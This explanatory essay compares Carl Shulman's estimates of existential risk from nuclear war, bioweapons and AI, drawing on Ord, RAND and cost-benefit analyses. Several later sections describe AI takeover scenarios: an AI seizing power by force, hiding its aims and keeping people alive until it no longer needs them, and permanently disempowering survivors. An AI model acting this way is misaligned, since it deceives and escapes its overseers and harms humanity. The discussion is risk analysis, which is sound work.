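None of this requires a nuclear winter, so the argument holds even if Los Alamos is right that little soot would rise. It depends much more on which countries fight. If China were also a target, as in the 150 Tg case of the 2022 famine study, it might be unable to take the lead. Grilo suggested that the United States might attack China to avoid losing its dominance. The loss of chip factories might also delay AGI everywhere, giving other countries more time to recover. A commenter under Ladish's 2020 post, who thought a large nuclear war was unusually likely to change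 humanity's long-term course, noted that the change could be for better or worse.

Grilo's post expressed suspicion of this kind of argument before Shulman made it. He described a pattern in which people first argue for a high existential risk from effects that researchers understand fairly well, such as famine. When these turn out to be smaller than expected, they turn to effects that nobody understands well, such as a war's influence on the values of future AI. This is a good reason to ask for evidence, but effects that are hard to study may still be large.

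In his replies to Shulman, Grilo said there had been little research on how much it would matter if China rather than the West developed powerful AI, or on how likely lock-in is. A paper on lock-in that Shulman co-wrote was mostly about whether it is feasible. Grilo said he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to AI lock-in this century was less than 1 in 100 million.

Shulman agreed that journals had published little on AI developed by dictatorships. But he did not consider lock-in a remote possibility if the Chinese Communist Party led the development of AGI, and he said his own views went beyond what the paper covered.

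Grilo's figure is hard to defend even with the numbers in his own post. His 1.31% annual chance of a nuclear attack comes to about 63% over 75 years, and he used forecasts that 11% of such conflicts would involve more than 1,000 detonations. Together these give roughly a 7% chance of a war that large by the end of the century. For the risk of lock-in to be below 1 in 100 million, fewer than one in seven million of those wars could lead to it, and nobody understands politics after a nuclear war well enough to be that confident.

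Grilo's better objection does not depend on this figure. He thought it would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence" if the best ways to reduce the immediate harm from nuclear war were also the best ways to prevent permanent dictatorship. Someone mainly worried about lock-in could work on AI directly or try to make China more democratic. Grilo also guessed that most of the risk of a permanent world dictatorship involves no major catastrophe. He cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users thought an AI dystopia by 2050 was about five times as likely as an AI apocalypse. But this comparison doesn't show how often a nuclear war would come before the dystopia.

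Shulman asked what Grilo wanted to conclude from the suspicious convergence. He guessed that any measure against nuclear war good enough to be among the best for future generations would also look tremendously valuable for the lives it saved now. Most of the willingness to pay for it should then come from people who value those lives. He and Grilo therefore disagree more about the size of the indirect risk than about what to do.

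### Whether civilization would recover

Permanent loss could also happen without a dictator, if the survivors never rebuilt an industrial civilization. Ladish expected them to keep the most important survival skills and to regain lost technology relatively quickly. The commenter who was unsure about the direction of change also thought recovery was likely, but was far less confident of that than that a war would leave survivors. The commenter said that permanently losing industrial technology would arguably be an existential catastrophe in itself, and would also leave people more exposed to natural disasters, since they could no longer deflect an asteroid.

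Ord explained in a forum comment how he allowed for this in *The Precipice*. For many risks, including nuclear war, he assumed that the collapse of civilization was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, and that civilization would have a 90% chance of recovering. A collapse with no recovery was therefore about as likely as direct extinction, so including it roughly doubled his estimate.

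His figure of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war would then consist of about 1 in 2,000 for direct extinction and 1 in 2,000 for permanent collapse. The direct extinction figure is already below Shulman's upper limit.

The result depends heavily on the 90% chance of recovery, for which Ord gave no detailed argument in the comment. His assumptions imply a 1 in 200 chance over a century that nuclear war causes a collapse. If the chance of recovery were 99%, permanent collapse would add only 1 in 20,000 to the risk. If it were 50%, it would add 1 in 400, more than doubling Ord's total. He also left out the effects of coming close to nuclear war, which could raise other risks, for example by making rival governments less willing to cooperate.

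Another commenter thought Ord was too optimistic about recovery. Ord expected leftover knowledge and technology to help a second industrial civilization develop more easily and quickly than the first. The commenter replied that old blueprints would at best take people as far as their predecessors had got, and that many designs depend on materials that might no longer be cheap. Computers, for instance, would presumably need a very different design without cheap plastics. The commenter added that a civilization without easy access to fossil fuels would develop more slowly and use up more of other resources, such as the phosphate rock used in fertilizer, so if it collapsed too, the next one would start with even less.

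This objection is stronger against repeated collapses than against a single one. A nuclear war would leave behind a lot of refined metal, and the survivors would know that electricity, vaccines and engines are possible, which the first inventors did not. But a slow recovery could be dangerous. The commenter mainly worried that people might spend much longer at a stage where they could destroy themselves but had not yet made themselves safe, which would make them less likely ever to get past it.

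Some estimates of the long-term damage are much higher than Ord's. In a 2022 paper led by David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, the loss from a full-scale nuclear war was estimated at 24% of the value of the long-term future in one model and 7% in another. If such a war had a 20% chance of happening in a century, Ord's total of 1 in 1,000 would imply a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe given the war. Denkenberger's figures are 48 and 14 times as high, though they measure something slightly different, since the future could lose value without an existential catastrophe, for example if people recovered but had worse institutions. A commenter who brought the figures to Shulman's attention thought both were too high, but still guessed that a war with thousands of detonations could significantly raise the long-term risk of extinction.

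Grilo goes furthest in the other direction. He thinks even human extinction would probably not be a permanent loss, because another intelligent species could evolve. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average, twice the time since the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years. If the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, the chance that no such species appears in that period is e^(−1,000/132), or about 0.05%.

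The formula is only as reliable as its figure of 132 million years, which Grilo based on a single case. Intelligent life evolved within 66 million years of the last mass extinction, but that may have been a rare accident. However unlikely it was, people could only ask the question on a planet where it had happened. Grilo also assumes that the new species would have values about as good as ours. Under the definition Shulman gave GiveWell, human extinction would be an existential catastrophe whatever evolved later.

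## Why Shulman ranks AI and bioweapons above nuclear war

By 2013 Shulman considered AI a greater threat to humanity's survival than nuclear war, although nuclear weapons could kill billions of people and the AI of the time could not. The existential risk from a disaster is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it then ends humanity or permanently cripples it. A fairly likely disaster can therefore be a small existential risk.

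Suppose disaster A has a 20% chance of happening this century, but only one in 1,000 such disasters would be permanent. Its existential risk is 1 in 5,000. If disaster B has a 2% chance of happening, and half of such disasters would be permanent, its existential risk is 1 in 100. B is a tenth as likely as A but poses fifty times the existential risk.

### The comparison with AI

Shulman's case in 2013 was mostly about how permanent each disaster would be. According to GiveWell's notes, he thought that if a nuclear war happened, the chance of extinction or permanent collapse "still appears low". He also argued that a nuclear winter would fade, but a hostile AI would become more capable over time, so people who survived its first attack would be in a steadily weaker position.

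Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley later put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at around 3% in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a book chapter they updated in 2025. They thought it would be reckless to assume less than 1%, given the number of close calls so far and the chance that new technology will upset deterrence. Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter and fewer warheads than some other researchers do, but he and Thornley still expect such a war to kill billions.

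For the other risks they mainly use Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*:

| Danger | Chance that it arises within a century | Chance of existential catastrophe if it does | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | 2% (implied) | 0.1% |
| Human-level AI | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | No separate figure | No separate figure | 3% |

A nuclear war is a disaster in itself, whereas human-level AI is a technology that might never cause one. But the last column measures the same thing in each row, and there the risk from AI is 100 times the risk from nuclear war.

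Shulman and Thornley say their view of the existential risk from AI is closer to Ord's than to the 5% median in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. According to AI Prophecy Index's *Thinker Profile*, Shulman gave a higher figure in June 2023, a 20–25% chance that AI takes over by force. Both estimates could be right, because an AI that seized power might still leave people a good future.

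If the chance of full-scale nuclear war is 3%, it is hard to argue that nuclear war is a larger risk than AI. Even if every such war killed everyone, the risk would be 3%, less than a third of Ord's figure for AI. If one in ten led to extinction or permanent loss, including through political damage and the use of other weapons, the risk would be 0.3%.

However, 3% is much lower than some of the estimates that Shulman and Thornley cite. Rodriguez combined forecasts of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia and got 0.38% a year, or about 32% over a century. Not all of those wars would be full-scale, but even if they all were, and one in ten caused a permanent catastrophe, the risk of such a catastrophe would be about 3%, still below Ord's figure for AI. So the ranking depends less on the chance of nuclear war than on whether the estimates for AI are roughly right.

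### Why bioweapons come in between

A government needs warheads and missiles to fight a nuclear war, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Shulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that biological weapons depend much more on knowledge and much less on large stocks of military hardware. He expected very capable AI to match the best human scientists in this field. Shulman and Thornley think a significant number of people can already cause a biological catastrophe and that the number will probably rise.

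A disease also spreads without further help from whoever released it, so the damage doesn't depend on the size of an arsenal. In a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. These answers suggest that about one in five pandemics of that size would leave nobody alive. That is ten times the 2% that Ord's figures imply for nuclear war, even though Ord also counts permanent collapse.

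The survey is weak evidence because people who go to such conferences probably worry more than most. GiveWell's notes mention the same problem with published predictions, since people who think a risk is large are more likely to write about it.

By Shulman's argument about recovery, bioweapons are still less of a threat than AI, because an epidemic can end on its own, as a nuclear winter does, and isolated groups may never catch the disease. In 2024 he wrote that concern for future generations would favour a focus on AI, "and to a lesser extent bio".

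Deterrence might also work less well on an AI than on nuclear powers, which hold back partly because a war would destroy their own cities. An AI that could run copies of itself in many places might not mind losing some of them, though one that depended on a few large data centres would have a lot to lose.

### How much of the AI risk is guesswork

Nuclear weapons exist, and people have used them in war, but human-level AI does not exist yet. Shulman and Thornley admit that this makes the estimates for AI "the most speculative" of the three. They also note that in an earlier survey, small changes in the wording of questions led to implausibly large changes in machine learning researchers' answers. The selection problem applies to Shulman himself, who had worked at an institute devoted to AI risk.

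Shulman told Patel that if something is quite likely to happen, it shouldn't be very hard to describe roughly how it could. Patel raised the objection that a strong chess program will beat you even though you can't say how. Shulman replied that people can still describe the general ways in which strong players win. A plausible outline makes an AI takeover more credible, but it doesn't establish whether the chance is 20% or 0.2%.

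The estimates for nuclear war are partly guesswork too, since nobody has seen an all-out nuclear war or the winter that might follow. And the AI estimates could be much too high without changing the order. Ord puts the risk at 10% for AI and about 0.1% for nuclear war, so his AI figure would have to be more than about 100 times too high to reverse his ranking.

### Could AI kill everyone?

If a nuclear war would leave survivors, an AI disaster might too. Researchers at RAND, which helped develop American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, examined this in 2025. They started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

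Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. But they judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. These findings support Shulman's view that biological weapons pose a greater extinction risk than nuclear ones, and they come from people who began as sceptics about AI risk.

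RAND concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without them. This last requirement weakens Shulman's argument about growing capability. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and make chips would become weaker if it killed them, and the survivors might then recover as they would from a nuclear winter.

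But an AI in that position has a strong reason to keep people alive until it can do without them. Shulman told Patel that governments might automate their industry and armies quickly for fear of falling behind rival countries. The AI would then need people much less.

*Yes RAND AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes RAND's conclusion. Someone in the discussion suggested asking doubters how many people an AI could kill at most. A doubter who answered "several billion" would be treating AI as Shulman treats nuclear war, and the argument would again be about whether the last survivors would die too.

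An AI could cause an existential catastrophe, though, without killing everyone. If it permanently took control and left a billion people alive but powerless, they would have lost most of their future. A billion survivors of a nuclear war would face hunger and disorder, but no more powerful opponent would be stopping them from rebuilding. This difference is the best reason to rank AI higher. RAND's study covered only extinction, so it doesn't show how likely a permanent loss of control is.

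### Counting only people who will exist anyway

Shulman thinks governments have reason to spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they don't share Parfit's concern for later generations. 80,000 Hours summarised his argument in October 2021 with a short calculation. US agencies would spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, so saving the whole population would be worth about $1,300 trillion. Ord put the total existential risk over a century at one in six. Reducing that risk by 1% would then be worth:

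$1,300 trillion × 1/6 × 1% ≈ $2.2 trillion

Shulman thought a 1% reduction would cost far less than that if governments spent the money well. The summary gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of probably more than 1,000 to 1, which implies a cost under about $2.2 billion.

The calculation counts only Americans who would die in the disaster, so it does not depend on whether it matters that future generations exist. Over a century, however, many of these people would be born after 2021. The calculation also assumes that every existential catastrophe would kill all Americans, and unlike government agencies, it does not discount later benefits.

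Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these problems by looking at a single decade. They consider measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They assume these measures would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. If Americans are as likely to die as anyone else, this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. After a steep discount of 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is still $646 billion, and about 80% of that goes to people already alive.

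The weakest step is their assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They estimate the chance of such a catastrophe at 1.85% per decade, so the measures would have to remove about one twentieth of it. They call this a low bar and consider 0.5 points more realistic. That would mean removing more than a quarter of the risk, and they give no detailed evidence that the measures would do so. On their most cautious assumptions, the spending breaks even if it removes about 3% of the risk, so the 1% reduction in the 2021 calculation would not be enough to justify a package this expensive.

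Shulman and Thornley expect the nuclear part to cost no more than $10 billion over the decade, compared with roughly $300 billion for biological threats and up to $10 billion for AI. If the chance of a full-scale war is 3% a century, or about 0.3% a decade, then with the same cautious values, $10 billion would pay for itself by cutting the decade's risk by one part in 200. Nuclear work can therefore be an excellent way to save lives even if the extinction risk is tiny.

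Counting only deaths also narrows the gap between nuclear war and AI, because Parfit's step from killing 99% of people to killing 100% adds only 1% of the population. With Ord's figures, the existential risk from AI is 100 times that from nuclear war. But a 5% chance of a war that kills five ninths of humanity gives each person about a 2.8% chance of dying. If every AI catastrophe kills everyone, the chance of dying from AI is 10%, less than four times as high.

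Shulman and Thornley think governments should use this ordinary kind of cost-benefit analysis, because voters would reject the sacrifices that an overriding concern for future generations could demand. They expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much as that concern would. The main exceptions are projects such as refuges to help civilization recover, which do little for people alive now. Ord disagrees that the argument from future generations demands too much. He thinks that, on many moral views, it would be especially bad for a generation to destroy all humanity, and worth a lot of extra effort to avoid.

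In the 2021 episode, Shulman also discussed why governments spend so little on rare disasters. He pointed to research showing that spending on flood defences rises for a few years after a massive flood, then falls as memories fade, though the risk has not changed.

### What this meant for his funding advice

Where the next dollar should go depends on more than the size of a risk. Shulman told GiveWell in 2013 that governments already spent billions of dollars a year on nuclear risks, so extra spending might achieve less. Some policies could even make nuclear war more likely. Asteroids were simpler, because more money for known methods helped and a bad policy would not make an impact more likely. AI got less attention than nuclear weapons or bioterrorism.

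Shulman judges nuclear projects much as GiveWell judges health charities, mainly by the harm they would prevent now. In 2024 he applied this standard especially to measures that would protect poor neutral countries from a nuclear winter. These measures could save many lives but would probably do little to reduce the indirect risks. An unusually effective way to prevent nuclear war could also help future generations, but he thought such opportunities were "extremely scarce".

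Shulman did support research on nuclear winter, and said in the 2021 interview that he had recommended funding it. He said he especially valued critical work that would show the theory was wrong if it was. He wanted policymakers to be able to trust the results despite suspicions of political bias. The research also makes sense as a way to save lives, because the amount of soot determines whether preparing for a global famine would help much.

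Open Philanthropy reportedly gave Robock's group at Rutgers about $3 million in 2017 and another $3 million in 2020. A forum commenter took the interview as evidence that Shulman had influenced the funding decision. Shulman says he backed such research, but that does not show how much his advice affected these grants. He also wants critical work, and funding the group with the most severe predictions does not provide that unless other researchers also get money to check its results.

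In his 2024 exchange with Grilo, Shulman said that, from additional funds, he had favoured giving nuclear work unconnected to AI less than 1% of what he would allocate to AI. That money would go to research with useful answers and to cheap, easy improvements. He said the near-term risks from AI were larger, more likely, more neglected and easier to reduce.

This is an adviser's judgement about additional donations, and it does not mean governments should spend a hundred times as much on AI as on nuclear security. The judgement depends on whether good AI projects are available, which is harder to check than how many people a famine would kill. Shulman said that recent progress in AI tended to reduce the nuclear share further, though a really effective way to avoid nuclear war might still turn up.
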